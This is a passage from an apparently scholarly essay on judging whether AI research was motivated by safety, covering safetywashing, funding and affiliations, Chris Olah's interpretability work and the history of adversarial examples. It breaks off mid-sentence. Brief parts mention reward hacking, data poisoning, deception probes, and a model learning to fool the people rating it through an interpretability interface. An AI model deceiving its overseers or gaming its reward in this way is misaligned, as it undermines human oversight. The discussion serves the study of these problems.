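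It would help to know whether papers with different funders state different values. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) proposes studying this in future work, and also extending the analysis from abstracts to introductions and full papers. The second extension could matter just as much, since several counts of safety papers rely on abstracts alone.

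Authors may also present ordinary capabilities work as safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use that term for passing off techniques as safety research when they improve safety no more than they improve everything else. To find out where this could happen, they first combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. This gave each model a single capabilities score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then checked whether the models that ranked high on that score also ranked high on each safety benchmark (a standard test of a model's safety).

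Scores on two common benchmarks of alignment with human preferences often rose with general capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades the answers in 80 conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous models. For comparison, capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore raise its alignment score by training a larger model and announce the result as progress on safety.

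This is good evidence that misrepresentation is possible, but it doesn't show how often it happens. A high correlation also doesn't show anyone's motive, because a researcher who sincerely wants safer models may choose a benchmark that mostly measures ability. Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which benchmarks those would be.

### Relabelling and the growth since 2023

The conference dataset has 101 safety papers from 2023 and 999 from 2026. If safety's share of accepted papers had stayed at its 2023 level, the growth of the conferences would have raised the number to only about 183. The other 816 or so come from the rise in safety's share, and relabelling could account for some of them.

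Relabelling is unlikely to explain the newest topics, because there was little older work to rename. Papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, on scheming and deception, and on monitoring were almost absent in the early years of the dataset. But these topics account for only 142 of the 2,328 safety papers. Interpretability and adversarial robustness together account for 955 (41%), and long before 2023 researchers had published plenty of work on both that could have been relabelled.

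Some researchers' work may have changed class because the technology changed. The safety class in this dataset covers frontier models. A 2019 paper on fooling image classifiers would probably have counted as reliability, while a 2025 paper by the same researcher on tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions would count as safety. The researcher could have had the same reasons for writing both, and both abstracts could be honest.

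Other authors may have already had the motive and only started to admit it when TAI became more respectable and mentioning it was less risky. If that explains much of the growth, newer abstracts are more accurate about motive than older ones. Some older papers that look like work from outside the field would then have been motivated by safety, and it would be a mistake to count them as unforeseen benefits.

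To separate these explanations, coders could classify papers from different years by their methods and results alone, with the titles, abstracts and introductions removed. If the share of safety papers still rose steeply, researchers must have changed what they do, but if it rose much less, they had mainly changed how they describe it. Comparing drafts of the same paper would also show whether authors had added or removed safety language while the experiments stayed the same. The compilers could not retrieve the full text of 45 safety papers from ICML in 2026 because their titles had changed significantly between the first and final versions, though those titles may have changed for any number of reasons.

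Relabelling probably explains part of the growth, but the yearly counts are no help in estimating how large that part is.

### Where the authors work

Researchers can tailor an abstract to its audience more easily than they can change the employer they list. For the conference dataset, the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper were searched for names on a list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a passing mention.

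In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers (56%) were connected to a listed organization or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text were (16%). The 2019 figure is uncertain because one paper more or less would change it by 11 percentage points. The 2026 figure is somewhat too low, since the compilers missed an estimated 10% of affiliations and a fixed list will leave out some newer groups. Correcting for the missed affiliations would raise it only to about 17%, so the fall is probably real.

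If we judged motive by these connections alone, we would classify about 800 of the 2026 papers as not safety-motivated. That is hard to believe, since some of them study how to stop AI systems from deceiving people. Most of the recent growth has come from outside the dedicated safety organizations, and we can't tell from affiliation whether the newcomers are worried about AI or have only adopted the vocabulary of AI safety.

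An organization's total also depends on which authors are counted. The compilers assigned each paper a primary organization, and a company qualified only if its own staff had led the work. Google DeepMind had 42 safety papers by that measure, and 107 when every paper with at least one DeepMind author was counted. The larger figure includes papers by university teams with a single DeepMind colleague, and that colleague's motives may have had little to do with the choice of topic.

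Steinhardt found a case in which having such a colleague may have determined whether a paper entered Riedel and Deibel's database. Dan Hendrycks was the first author of two papers from the same year on how image classifiers perform on unfamiliar images. The database included the one with DeepMind co-authors, which presented AugMix, a method that trains a classifier on blends of distorted images. It left out the other, which tested classifiers on common image flaws such as blur and noise and had no DeepMind co-authors, even though that paper had four times as many citations and would easily have topped the list for 2019.

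Riedel replied that the database was biased towards safety organizations rather than large ones, and that small organizations had the biggest advantage because they tended to answer emails. The compilers found papers mainly by asking safety organizations what they had produced and by following the references in review articles. They had no easy way to track safety researchers who worked alone. Steinhardt accepted the correction but thought DeepMind still benefited a lot, and worried that the bias hurt junior PhD students most.

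A record of unforeseen payoffs has the same bias. If a student works on robustness because of TAI, but in a department with no safety group, the paper is less likely to reach the database. If safety researchers later find it useful, a historian who trusts the database will wrongly count it as a lucky benefit from outside the field. This error makes the case against impact stories look stronger than it is. Counting only papers tagged "NotSafety" as outside work would reduce the error, since the compilers may never have seen a paper that is missing from the database.

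### Who paid for the research

Acknowledgements sometimes name a safety funder when nothing else in a paper points to safety in the TAI sense. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) is a well-known example from interpretability. Its method estimates, without retraining, how a model's answer would change if one training example had counted slightly more. A developer can use this to trace a mistake to the data that caused it.

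Koh and Liang demonstrated several uses of their method. They deliberately skewed the training data for a model that predicted which hospital patients would be readmitted, so that it made mistakes about children. The method picked out the four children left in the data, each of whom was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. They also used the method to attack an image classifier, and could reverse its answer on 57% of the 591 test images it had classified correctly by making an invisible change to a single training image. A coder could reasonably file the paper under interpretability, reliability or security. Its acknowledgements list an award from the Future of Life Institute and a faculty fellowship from Microsoft Research, so a coder who went by funding could label it a safety paper or an industry paper.

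*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) reads like a security paper. Data poisoning means slipping false examples into a model's training data to make it fail. The paper shows how to set an upper limit on the harm from a whole family of such attacks, and it mentions uses such as detecting malicious software. The Future of Life Institute supported this work too, as did Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds research on AI risk among other causes. Steinhardt also had graduate fellowships from the Hertz Foundation and the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

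Judging motive by funding would separate even two teams that were working on the same problem. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, describes Wong and Kolter's paper as parallel and independent work. Each team compared its results with the other's, and Wong and Kolter supplied a trained network for the comparison. Yet Wong and Kolter had an award from DARPA, the research agency of the US military, while Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang acknowledged the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy in their follow-up, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018). The follow-up also thanks Wong and Kolter for their help.

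| Paper | What the method is for | Support acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Explaining, debugging and attacking models through their training data | Future of Life Institute; Microsoft Research |
| Steinhardt, Koh and Liang | Limiting the damage from poisoned training data | Future of Life Institute; Open Philanthropy; Hertz and NSF fellowships for Steinhardt |
| Wong and Kolter | Proving that a classifier resists adversarial examples | DARPA |
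| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, follow-up paper | Proving that a classifier resists adversarial examples | Future of Life Institute; Open Philanthropy; Hertz and NSF fellowships for Steinhardt |

Steinhardt was puzzled that Riedel and Deibel's database originally included the work by Raghunathan and colleagues but not Wong and Kolter's. The grants may help explain this. The compilers tried to cover the full output of 17 organizations, including the Future of Life Institute, and they linked a paper to an organization if its authors had acknowledged funding from that organization. They would not have found a paper through a DARPA award.

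A grant is better evidence of the funder's motive than of the author's. The Future of Life Institute presumably funded these projects because it hoped they would make AI safer. The researchers may have shared that hope, or they may have already wanted to do the work and looked for funding. A grant can also draw people to a topic they would otherwise have ignored. Many papers have several funders, and not all of them reveal why the work was done. Steinhardt had at least four sources of support for the paper on data poisoning, including the Hertz Foundation and the NSF, which chose him as a promising student.

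The absence of a safety grant is weak evidence too. Wong and Kolter could have worried about TAI while taking money from DARPA. Some supporters of safety research also rarely appear in acknowledgements. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for example, does not require the researchers it helps to mention it. In the conference dataset, 120 safety papers credit Open Philanthropy, 10 credit the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 credit the Future of Life Institute, so a historian who coded motive by philanthropic funding would largely be recording which work Open Philanthropy chose to fund.

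Grants are better evidence of whether a project would have failed a demand for an impact story. A funder that supports a project for safety reasons has usually accepted some account of how it might help. So even if influence functions later proved valuable to safety researchers, Koh and Liang's paper would be a doubtful example of work that impact stories would have prevented, whatever their own reasons for writing it. But grants often cover a broad programme, and researchers may think of a particular method only after the money arrives. A historian would need the original application to see whether anyone had promised a benefit to safety and whether influence functions were part of the plan.

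## Interpretability researchers' own accounts of their reasons

Researchers sometimes explain years later why they did a piece of work, and their explanations can supply what abstracts and acknowledgements leave out. Among interpretability researchers, Chris Olah has left the fullest record of his reasons. He studied the insides of neural networks at Google, led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and then helped found Anthropic. Safety researchers have adopted many of the methods he helped develop. Whether his early work counts as an unforeseen benefit to safety depends on when he began to worry about AI and whether that worry influenced his choice of subject.

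### Olah's work before 2016

Olah gave his most detailed account of these years in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. He had a two-year fellowship that let him work on whatever he liked, and he spent the first year on 3D printers. He then joined a seminar in Toronto that Michael Nielsen was running to prepare a textbook on neural networks. Networks could do things that nobody knew how to program, and nobody knew how they did them. Olah says that from the age of 19 he could not get the question of how they worked out of his head.

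In 2012 or 2013, Olah also had dinner with his friend Dario Amodei, then a graduate student and now Anthropic's chief executive, and Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky told Olah that his 3D printing software was not valuable. Wiblin asked whether Karnofsky had suggested machine learning instead. Olah replied, "No, not at all," and said he was already excited about it for other reasons.

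His first posts fit that account. The problem Olah states in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) is that it is hard to tell what a network is doing, or what went wrong when it fails. He looked at networks with only a few neurons in each layer because he could draw how each layer bends the data. In *Visualizing Representations* (2015), he moved on to larger networks using dimensionality reduction, which places points from a space of hundreds of dimensions on a flat map, keeping similar points together as far as possible. One map showed how a translation network represented English sentences, and Olah was surprised that the network had grouped them mostly by their first word.

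Olah writes in the 2015 essay that his real goal is to understand the internal operations of deep networks. He does not mention AI safety or discuss accidents or catastrophes, but he ends by hoping that good interfaces will make AI "a cognitive tool that extends the human mind" rather than a black box. A coder who regards loss of human understanding as a harm could find a safety motive in that sentence.

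Later in 2015 he dropped his other projects to work on DeepDream, a technique that his colleague Alex Mordvintsev had discovered. Normally a network's weights change during training while the images stay fixed. DeepDream keeps the weights fixed and changes the image x, step by step, to make a chosen set of neurons fire as strongly as possible:

x* = the image x that maximizes a(x)

where a(x) is the neurons' activation. Olah found that he could do the same for a whole category of object. The image for "barbell" came out with arms attached, so the network had partly learned to recognize barbells by the people lifting them. A safety researcher would want to catch that sort of mistake, since a model that is right for the wrong reasons may fail in a new setting. What Olah remembers is the excitement and the mystery.

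He may still have had safety in mind, because some of his friends did. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt joined Karnofsky in 2013 for a meeting with MIRI about its strategy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Olah also recalls confusing colleagues at Google when he tried to talk to them about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI.

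Some of the same people appear in a record from the time, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*. It contains notes of two discussions in March and April 2015, which were part of an investigation of machine learning. The summary lists research areas, past and future applications, systemic problems in the field, and important goals that industry and other funders neglect. Safety is not on the list, though it could fall under neglected goals.

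Olah had therefore probably heard the arguments about AI risk before 2016. None of this evidence shows that he accepted them then, or that they influenced his research. A careful coder would mark the 2014 and 2015 posts "unknown" rather than "not safety-motivated", because no one has established whether safety motivated them.

### The public statements of 2016 to 2018

Olah's concern became public in June 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which discussed accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Olah was the second of six authors and also wrote Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016). In it he called the paper's five problems long-term research questions, minor at the time but important for future systems. Karnofsky (2016) wrote, in a post also titled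 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that four of the six authors, including Olah, were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy.

In *Transcript*, an interview about the paper, Conn (2016) describes watching four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticing how often researchers insisted that people should discuss only short-term issues. Olah publicly supported discussing longer-term issues too.

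But the five problems did not include interpretability. They were:

- avoiding harmful side effects
- stopping a system from gaming its reward
- supervising a system when feedback is expensive
- exploring safely
- coping with unfamiliar surroundings

The paper is good evidence that Olah cared about safety in 2016, but much weaker evidence that safety was why he studied the insides of networks. People can work on one project out of concern for safety and on another out of curiosity, so a coder who attributes the same motive to both is making an assumption.

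In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert refined the DeepDream method until it could show what individual neurons respond to. They said they did the work because people need to be able to understand neural networks. They did not connect it to accidents or to advanced AI, so the paper does not settle whether safety motivated them.

Olah and his co-authors connected interpretability to safety in a short passage of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) about training models on human feedback. People who rate a model's answers can correct only the faults that show up in those answers, so they will miss faults that rarely appear during training. Olah and his co-authors suggested letting people see and rate the model's decision process as well, so that it would learn to make the right decisions for the right reasons. They also warned that a model trained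 to look good in such an interface might learn to fool the people using it.

That passage is an impact story, more specific than many, but a coder could easily miss it because most of the paper is about interfaces. Google Research's announcement, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, presents the work as a continuation of DeepDream and an attempt to answer one of the most exciting questions in deep learning, how networks do what they do. A later paper in the same line, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, likewise introduces its method as a way to make a network's hidden layers understandable.

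### Whether the concern was private

In November 2019, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a long account of Olah's opinions. Hubinger (2019) wrote that Olah had many thoughts about how interpretability could help with the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and that these "haven't really been recorded previously". On its own, this remark gives the impression that Olah had kept a motive private for years.

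The rest of the post corrects that impression. Hubinger mentions *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* just before the remark and later quotes the 2018 passage on human feedback. But nobody had written down the whole argument, which has four parts. Researchers could inspect a model for dangerous flaws before releasing it, design models deliberately instead of by trial and error, and give feedback on how a model reaches its answers. They could also use a model as a "microscope", reading off what it has learned about the world without letting it act.

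Olah had talked about safety in public since 2016 and had linked it to interpretability in print since 2018, but he left it out of much of his technical writing. *Feature Visualization* could therefore have had a private motive even though its first author's worries about AI were public.

Olah's comments under Hubinger's post suggest why an author might not mention safety in a paper. In 2018 he asked a number of respected machine learning researchers what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all wanted to learn from it how to improve their models. An author hoping to interest those researchers would have had little reason to mention AGI.

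The microscope idea also shows how people can come to associate earlier work with a later purpose. To illustrate the idea, Hubinger quotes *Visualizing Representations*, in which Olah compared a neural network to a telescope: looking through it teaches people something about the instrument and more about the stars. Olah was writing in 2015 about making complicated data visible, but by 2019 the same thought had become part of a proposal for avoiding dangerous AI agents. Someone who found Olah's essay through Hubinger's post might well classify it as safety research.

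Olah called the post a pretty accurate description of his present views, but that doesn't establish what he thought five years earlier. He also gave much of the credit to others, saying that Nielsen and Shan Carter had shaped the microscope idea and Nick Cammarata had named it. He added that not everyone in their circle agreed with him about safety. Most of these papers have several authors, so a coding rule needs to specify whether one author's concern about safety is enough to count a paper as motivated by it.

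### What Olah said about motive afterwards

In another comment under the post, Olah wrote that he was probably "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". He was replying to Ben Pace, who had asked in effect why Olah kept working on a problem that others had found intractable. Olah meant that he was motivated more by the beauty of the partial answers than by an expectation of success. Either motive is compatible with wanting to make AI safer, though out of context the remark sounds like an admission that safety was not his reason.

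The 2021 interviews contain both motives. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Wiblin began by suggesting that Olah had been contributing to AI alignment in some form for about eight years, which would include the period of the early posts. Olah neither accepted nor rejected this description, and answered that he was not very confident about what the safety problem was. Later he said that catching failures nobody has thought to test for was a big part of his motivation, then rephrased this as a way that studying the systems could make them safer. The second version describes a benefit rather than a motive, so a coder needs to know which he meant.

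In the other interview, he told Wiblin more plainly that he cared about how networks work "for safety reasons", and also because it was an incredibly strange thing about the world that he wanted to understand. He also said that a researcher can find neglected problems by caring about something most people don't, such as safety, or by having an insight most people lack. He thought the second described much of his own work, since he was betting that people could understand neural networks if they put in enough effort.

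In a 2023 talk, recorded as *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said he hoped interpretability would one day let researchers rule out that a model would ever deliberately do some harmful thing, and he called this goal very motivating. He finished by saying that he was most moved emotionally by his belief that neural networks are full of beautiful structure. His account of his first posts has not changed. Commenting on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an essay based on his 2014 post, he described that post and its sequels as an attempt to understand neural networks using topology, the mathematics of shapes under stretching and bending.

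On this evidence, Olah's interpretability work from about 2018 counts as safety-motivated if safety only has to be part of the reason for it. It might well not count if safety has to be the main reason, because whenever he compares the two, he gives curiosity at least as much weight as safety.

### Two papers with no known safety motive

Zeiler and Fergus began their 2013 paper on visualizing image classifiers by observing that these networks worked very well but that nobody clearly understood why, or how to improve them. Olah's post of the following April opens in nearly the same way, so a coder with only the two texts would have to treat them alike. But later evidence separates the two cases, because Olah went on to write and talk about safety, while Zeiler, by Olah's account, did a little work on understanding networks and then more or less stopped. There is no known sign that Zeiler or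 Fergus was thinking about AI risk, so their paper is a fairly secure example of interpretability research done for other reasons.

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio's *Understanding Intermediate Layers Using Linear Classifier Probes* (2016) is harder to classify than it looks. A linear probe is a small classifier that tests what information one layer of a network contains. The researcher feeds examples through a trained network, records the activations h of the chosen layer, and fits

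p = softmax(Wh + b)

where softmax turns scores into probabilities for each possible label. Training adjusts only W and b, so the network itself stays as it was. If so simple a classifier can predict the label well, the layer must already hold the information in an accessible form. Alain and Bengio applied probes to two well-known image classifiers and found that the categories became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. They offered the method as a way to build intuition about models and diagnose problems in training. Safety researchers now train probes to detect signs of deception in language models.

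Nothing in that description suggests a worry about advanced AI, but Bengio had already signed a public letter on the subject. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter on 11 January 2015, almost two years before the probes paper. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for more research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems do what people want. A coder who relied on public statements from the time could reasonably count Bengio as a researcher with safety concerns.

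Bengio has since said that he began to take the danger of losing control of AI seriously only in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, although he had come across the arguments earlier. If so, concern about that danger cannot have been why he worked on probes in 2016.

Bengio's memory is probably better evidence here than his signature. More than 11,000 people signed the letter, including the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies train their models on. Its wording was mild enough that people could support it without changing their research. Bengio also has no obvious reason to make himself look slow to notice a danger, though a sudden change of mind makes a more striking story than a gradual one. His account doesn't cover the reasons of his co-author, Alain.

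The same letter is not evidence either way about Olah. The institute does not name him among the prominent signatories, but those it names are a tiny fraction of the total.

Early in Olah's career, Bengio also accepted him as a PhD student, although Olah never took up the place. In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah thanked Bengio for his support and comments. Any division between safety researchers and everyone else would split groups like this one.

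### "Mechanistic" as a name for a community

Coders who know nothing about an author may be tempted to judge an interpretability paper by its vocabulary, particularly the word "mechanistic". Olah explains the term by comparing a trained network to software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into a binary file that people can hardly read. A trained network is like a binary that never had source code, and mechanistic interpretability tries to recover an equivalent. In one image classifier, for example, Olah's team traced how a car-detecting neuron uses the output of neurons that detect windows and wheels, responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out this programme as a search for meaningful algorithms in a network's weights.

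Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, in *Mechanistic?* (2024), found that researchers use the word "mechanistic" in four ways. The narrow technical sense covers only studies that make claims about cause and effect inside a model, while the broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The other two senses are cultural. Some people use "mechanistic interpretability" for a particular community, which developed largely apart from the natural language processing researchers who were already studying language models. Others now use it for all interpretability research, including the work of those earlier researchers.

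The community has close ties to AI safety, so use of the word is some evidence of motive. It can still mislead a coder, because a linguist with no interest in AI risk may adopt the fashionable term, while a safety researcher who trains probes may never use it. The word's technical senses don't help either, because researchers can run the same causal experiment on a network's insides for different reasons.

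Later histories can apply the safety label to work that was not originally presented that way. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei dates the early era of mechanistic interpretability to 2014–2020, after a long discussion of the dangers that make the field important. That period includes Olah's first posts, in which he gave no safety reason. Amodei admits that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic inevitably affects his view of the history. He also says Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage in industries where customers want explanations, so even work from the centre of this community can have more than one purpose.

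### How far to trust testimony

Olah described the dinner with Karnofsky about eight years after it happened. He wasn't sure which year it was and couldn't remember Karnofsky's exact argument. His memory of why neural networks fascinated him at 19 may be no more precise, and he has had many occasions since to turn it into a story. Interviewers also make such accounts less reliable, as Wiblin did by presenting all of Olah's research as work on alignment.

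Career interests can also affect how researchers explain their motives. Olah helped found a company that presents itself as focused on safety, so he had a reason to claim that safety motivated him from the start. He emphasized curiosity instead, which makes his account more believable. But scientists admire people who follow a question for its own sake, so this account could also help his reputation.

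The two motives also often lead to the same work. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a set of notes from a July 2017 discussion, records his view that the most valuable safety research also helps to solve present-day problems. A researcher who agrees with him can choose a project for both reasons without having to find out which mattered more, and if asked years later might sincerely name either.

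Documents from the time can correct some of this. Olah's early posts confirm that he was already trying to understand networks in 2014, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* shows that he was concerned about safety before he joined a safety company. A technical paper is stronger evidence than a signature on a letter because it takes far more commitment, and notes of a conversation are useful because they can include thoughts that an author would cut from a publication. There is no statement from Olah about AI risk from before 2016 to compare with his later memories. This doesn't show that he was unconcerned, but a historian would need letters or emails from those years to go further.

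A paper's code can change as each kind of evidence comes in. The question in the table is whether safety was at least part of the reason for the work.

| Work | From the text alone | Adding the public record of the time | Adding later testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus (2013) | No | No | No |
| Olah's posts (2014–2015) | No | No, since only his friends' concern is on record | Unknown; Olah recalls curiosity but does not rule out concern |
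| Alain and Bengio (2016) | No | Arguable, because Bengio had signed the open letter | No for Bengio, unknown for Alain |
| *Feature Visualization* (2017) | No | Plausible, because Olah had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Probably, at least for Olah |
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) | Yes, from one passage | Yes | Yes |

Coders who read only the texts would count four of these five works as research from outside safety. Given all the evidence, only Zeiler and Fergus's paper clearly fits that description, and Alain and Bengio's probably does.

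## Adversarial examples as security, science or safety

Olah left safety out of many of his papers, so a coder has to look for his motives elsewhere. Researchers who study adversarial examples usually do explain why, but groups have given different reasons for very similar experiments. Some wanted to stop criminals from getting past a filter, and others wanted to know why neural networks fail so strangely. A few connected those failures to accidents with more capable AI.

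### Spam filters and malware

The security motive came first. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) started from a practical problem with spam filters. The filters learned which words were typical of spam and worked well at first, but spammers soon added innocent words to their emails and broke up the suspicious ones with stray punctuation. The paper's opening describes data "actively manipulated by an adversary". Its other examples include fraud, terrorists who disguise their identities, and online merchants who keep changing their websites to defeat price-comparison programs.

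Dalvi and colleagues modelled filtering as a game in which both sides have costs. A spammer changes an email x into x′ only if

W(x, x′) < ΔU

where W is the total cost of the changes and ΔU is what the spammer gains by getting past the filter. Too many changes would spoil the email as an advertisement. Dalvi and colleagues also wanted to save labour, because people had to repair the filters by hand each time spammers adapted.

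Later researchers kept the security motive but argued about how to describe the attacker. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) called it unrealistic to assume, as earlier work had, that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) used software that detects network break-ins as its main example, and distinguished attackers who corrupt the training data from those who look for weaknesses in the finished system.

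Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, likewise begin with "security-sensitive applications" such as spam filtering and malware detection. They tested detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attacker starts from a malicious file x₀ and looks for the version x that the detector finds least suspicious:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

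Here g is the detector's suspicion score and d measures how much the attacker has changed. The limit d_max represents how much effort the attacker can make, and the application adds other limits. In a PDF file, for instance, an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove any. The stated motive is easier to believe because Biggio and colleagues took these restrictions from a task that real criminals face.

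### A puzzle about neural networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published a very similar method in the same year, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), but for a different reason. They open by saying that neural networks can have "counter-intuitive properties", and they describe two. One concerns interpretability research, which had been studying what single neurons respond to. Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of neurons looked just as meaningful. Their co-author Rob Fergus also co-wrote the 2013 paper on visualising image classifiers.

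The other property was that a change too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify an image. To find such changes, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest alteration r that would produce a wrong label l of their choice:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

The researchers used this method to make a well-known image classifier label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". They were more surprised that many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data.

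Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the change to the input and looked for the strongest effect, while Szegedy and colleagues fixed the effect and looked for the smallest change. A coder who read only the methods would probably put both papers in the same category. Removing the introductions is a good way to detect relabelling, but here it would also remove the clearest evidence that the two teams had different motives.

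The word "adversarial" is no better a guide to motivation. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" for their altered images, but the opening of their paper doesn't mention an attacker. Classifying every paper that uses the word as security research would therefore misclassify theirs.

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) objected to histories that start the field with this discovery. They trace the field back to spam research in 2004 and point to a 2007 workshop on machine learning and computer security. They argue that the work on deep networks independently rediscovered well-known phenomena. If so, curiosity about neural networks was not the only route to these results. Judging by the openings of their papers, the earlier researchers were not worried about TAI either, so this history changes who deserves credit for any benefit to TAI safety, but the benefit was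 still unplanned.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took up the puzzle and offered an explanation. Earlier guesses had blamed the complexity of deep networks, but they argued that the networks were too close to linear. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by ε in the most damaging direction, the total shifts by

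ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the shift is only 0.1 for 100 inputs but 10 for 10,000 inputs. An image has so many pixels that invisible changes to each can add up to a large effect.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw adversarial examples as exposing "fundamental blind spots in our training algorithms", and tried to fix those blind spots by training on adversarial examples. In one experiment, this cut a network's error rate on ordinary handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. For a larger network of the same kind, it also cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The abstract mentions the small gain in ordinary accuracy but not the much larger gain in robustness. A team mainly interested in security would probably have reported the robustness gain instead.

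Goodfellow's definition of adversarial examples changed. The 2014 paper defines them by the small, worst-case change to the input. By 2017, Goodfellow and several co-authors were defining them as inputs that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. A historian who applied the later definition to the earlier paper would find a security motive that it does not state.

### Accidents and reward hacking

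In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, brought some of this research into a discussion of AI safety. The paper is about accidents, and it lists security as a separate topic alongside privacy and fairness. Its section on robustness considers models that are trained on one distribution of data and used on another, with no attacker involved. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clear recordings may do badly in a noisy room while still assigning high confidence to its answers.

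Amodei and colleagues cite the papers by Szegedy and Goodfellow and their co-authors under reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward comes from a neural network that rates how tidy a room looks. The robot might find an odd arrangement that the network rates as perfectly tidy, much as Szegedy and colleagues found images that a classifier mislabelled as an ostrich. The system itself exploits the error while seeking reward, without a human attacker. Amodei and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a partial defence.

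Goodfellow and colleagues had developed adversarial training to explain a puzzle and improve accuracy, and within about 18 months safety researchers were proposing it for a different purpose. This is a good candidate for an unforeseen benefit, even if a coder counts all security research as safety research, because the 2014 paper was not framed as security. But the safety use was only a proposal, and Amodei and colleagues warn that adversarial examples are just one form of reward hacking. They also thank Goodfellow for helpful discussions, which shows that he was in contact with safety researchers by 2016 but not what his reasons were in 2014.

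### Checking the security motive against real attackers

By 2018 there was a large literature on defences against adversarial examples, and many of the papers cited security as their purpose. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, checked whether the attackers in these papers resembled real ones. Goodfellow, one of the authors, had also co-written some of the papers they criticised.

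Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty recent papers used nearly the same rules. The attacker receives an input picked at random, such as a photograph from the test data, and may change it only by a small amount. Many of the papers stressed that people would not notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues therefore listed the kinds of input attackers might be free to submit, and looked for a real product or service that matched each one.

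| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody could detect | No compelling example found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that would not arouse suspicion | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past both face recognition and guards |
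| Anything that carries a particular content | Spam or working malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Viewers of a pirated boxing match will put up with cropping or a strange border, so the pirate does not need to make invisible changes. Spammers write their own messages rather than starting from one picked at random. In most of these cases, an attacker might benefit from subtlety but could succeed without it.

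Gilmer and colleagues then went through the scenarios that the papers mentioned. The most common was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars crash. That takes skill and may not work, whereas anyone can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway, since some blow down in the wind. In another paper's scenario, a criminal alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount. Ordinary forgery may serve the criminal better, because a bank clerk who compares the image with the transaction will reverse the payment if the amounts don't match.

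The usual measure of how much an image has changed was also a problem. It compares images pixel by pixel, so moving a whole picture one pixel sideways counts as a large change, although people would barely notice it.

An attacker can also succeed without changing anything, by submitting ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake. Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed was open to this, and many had made it easier by raising the error rate on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how to weigh these errors, and the paper gives his view separately. He thought researchers should estimate the conditions in which people will use the model, including how often an attacker is present. If that fraction is p, the expected error is

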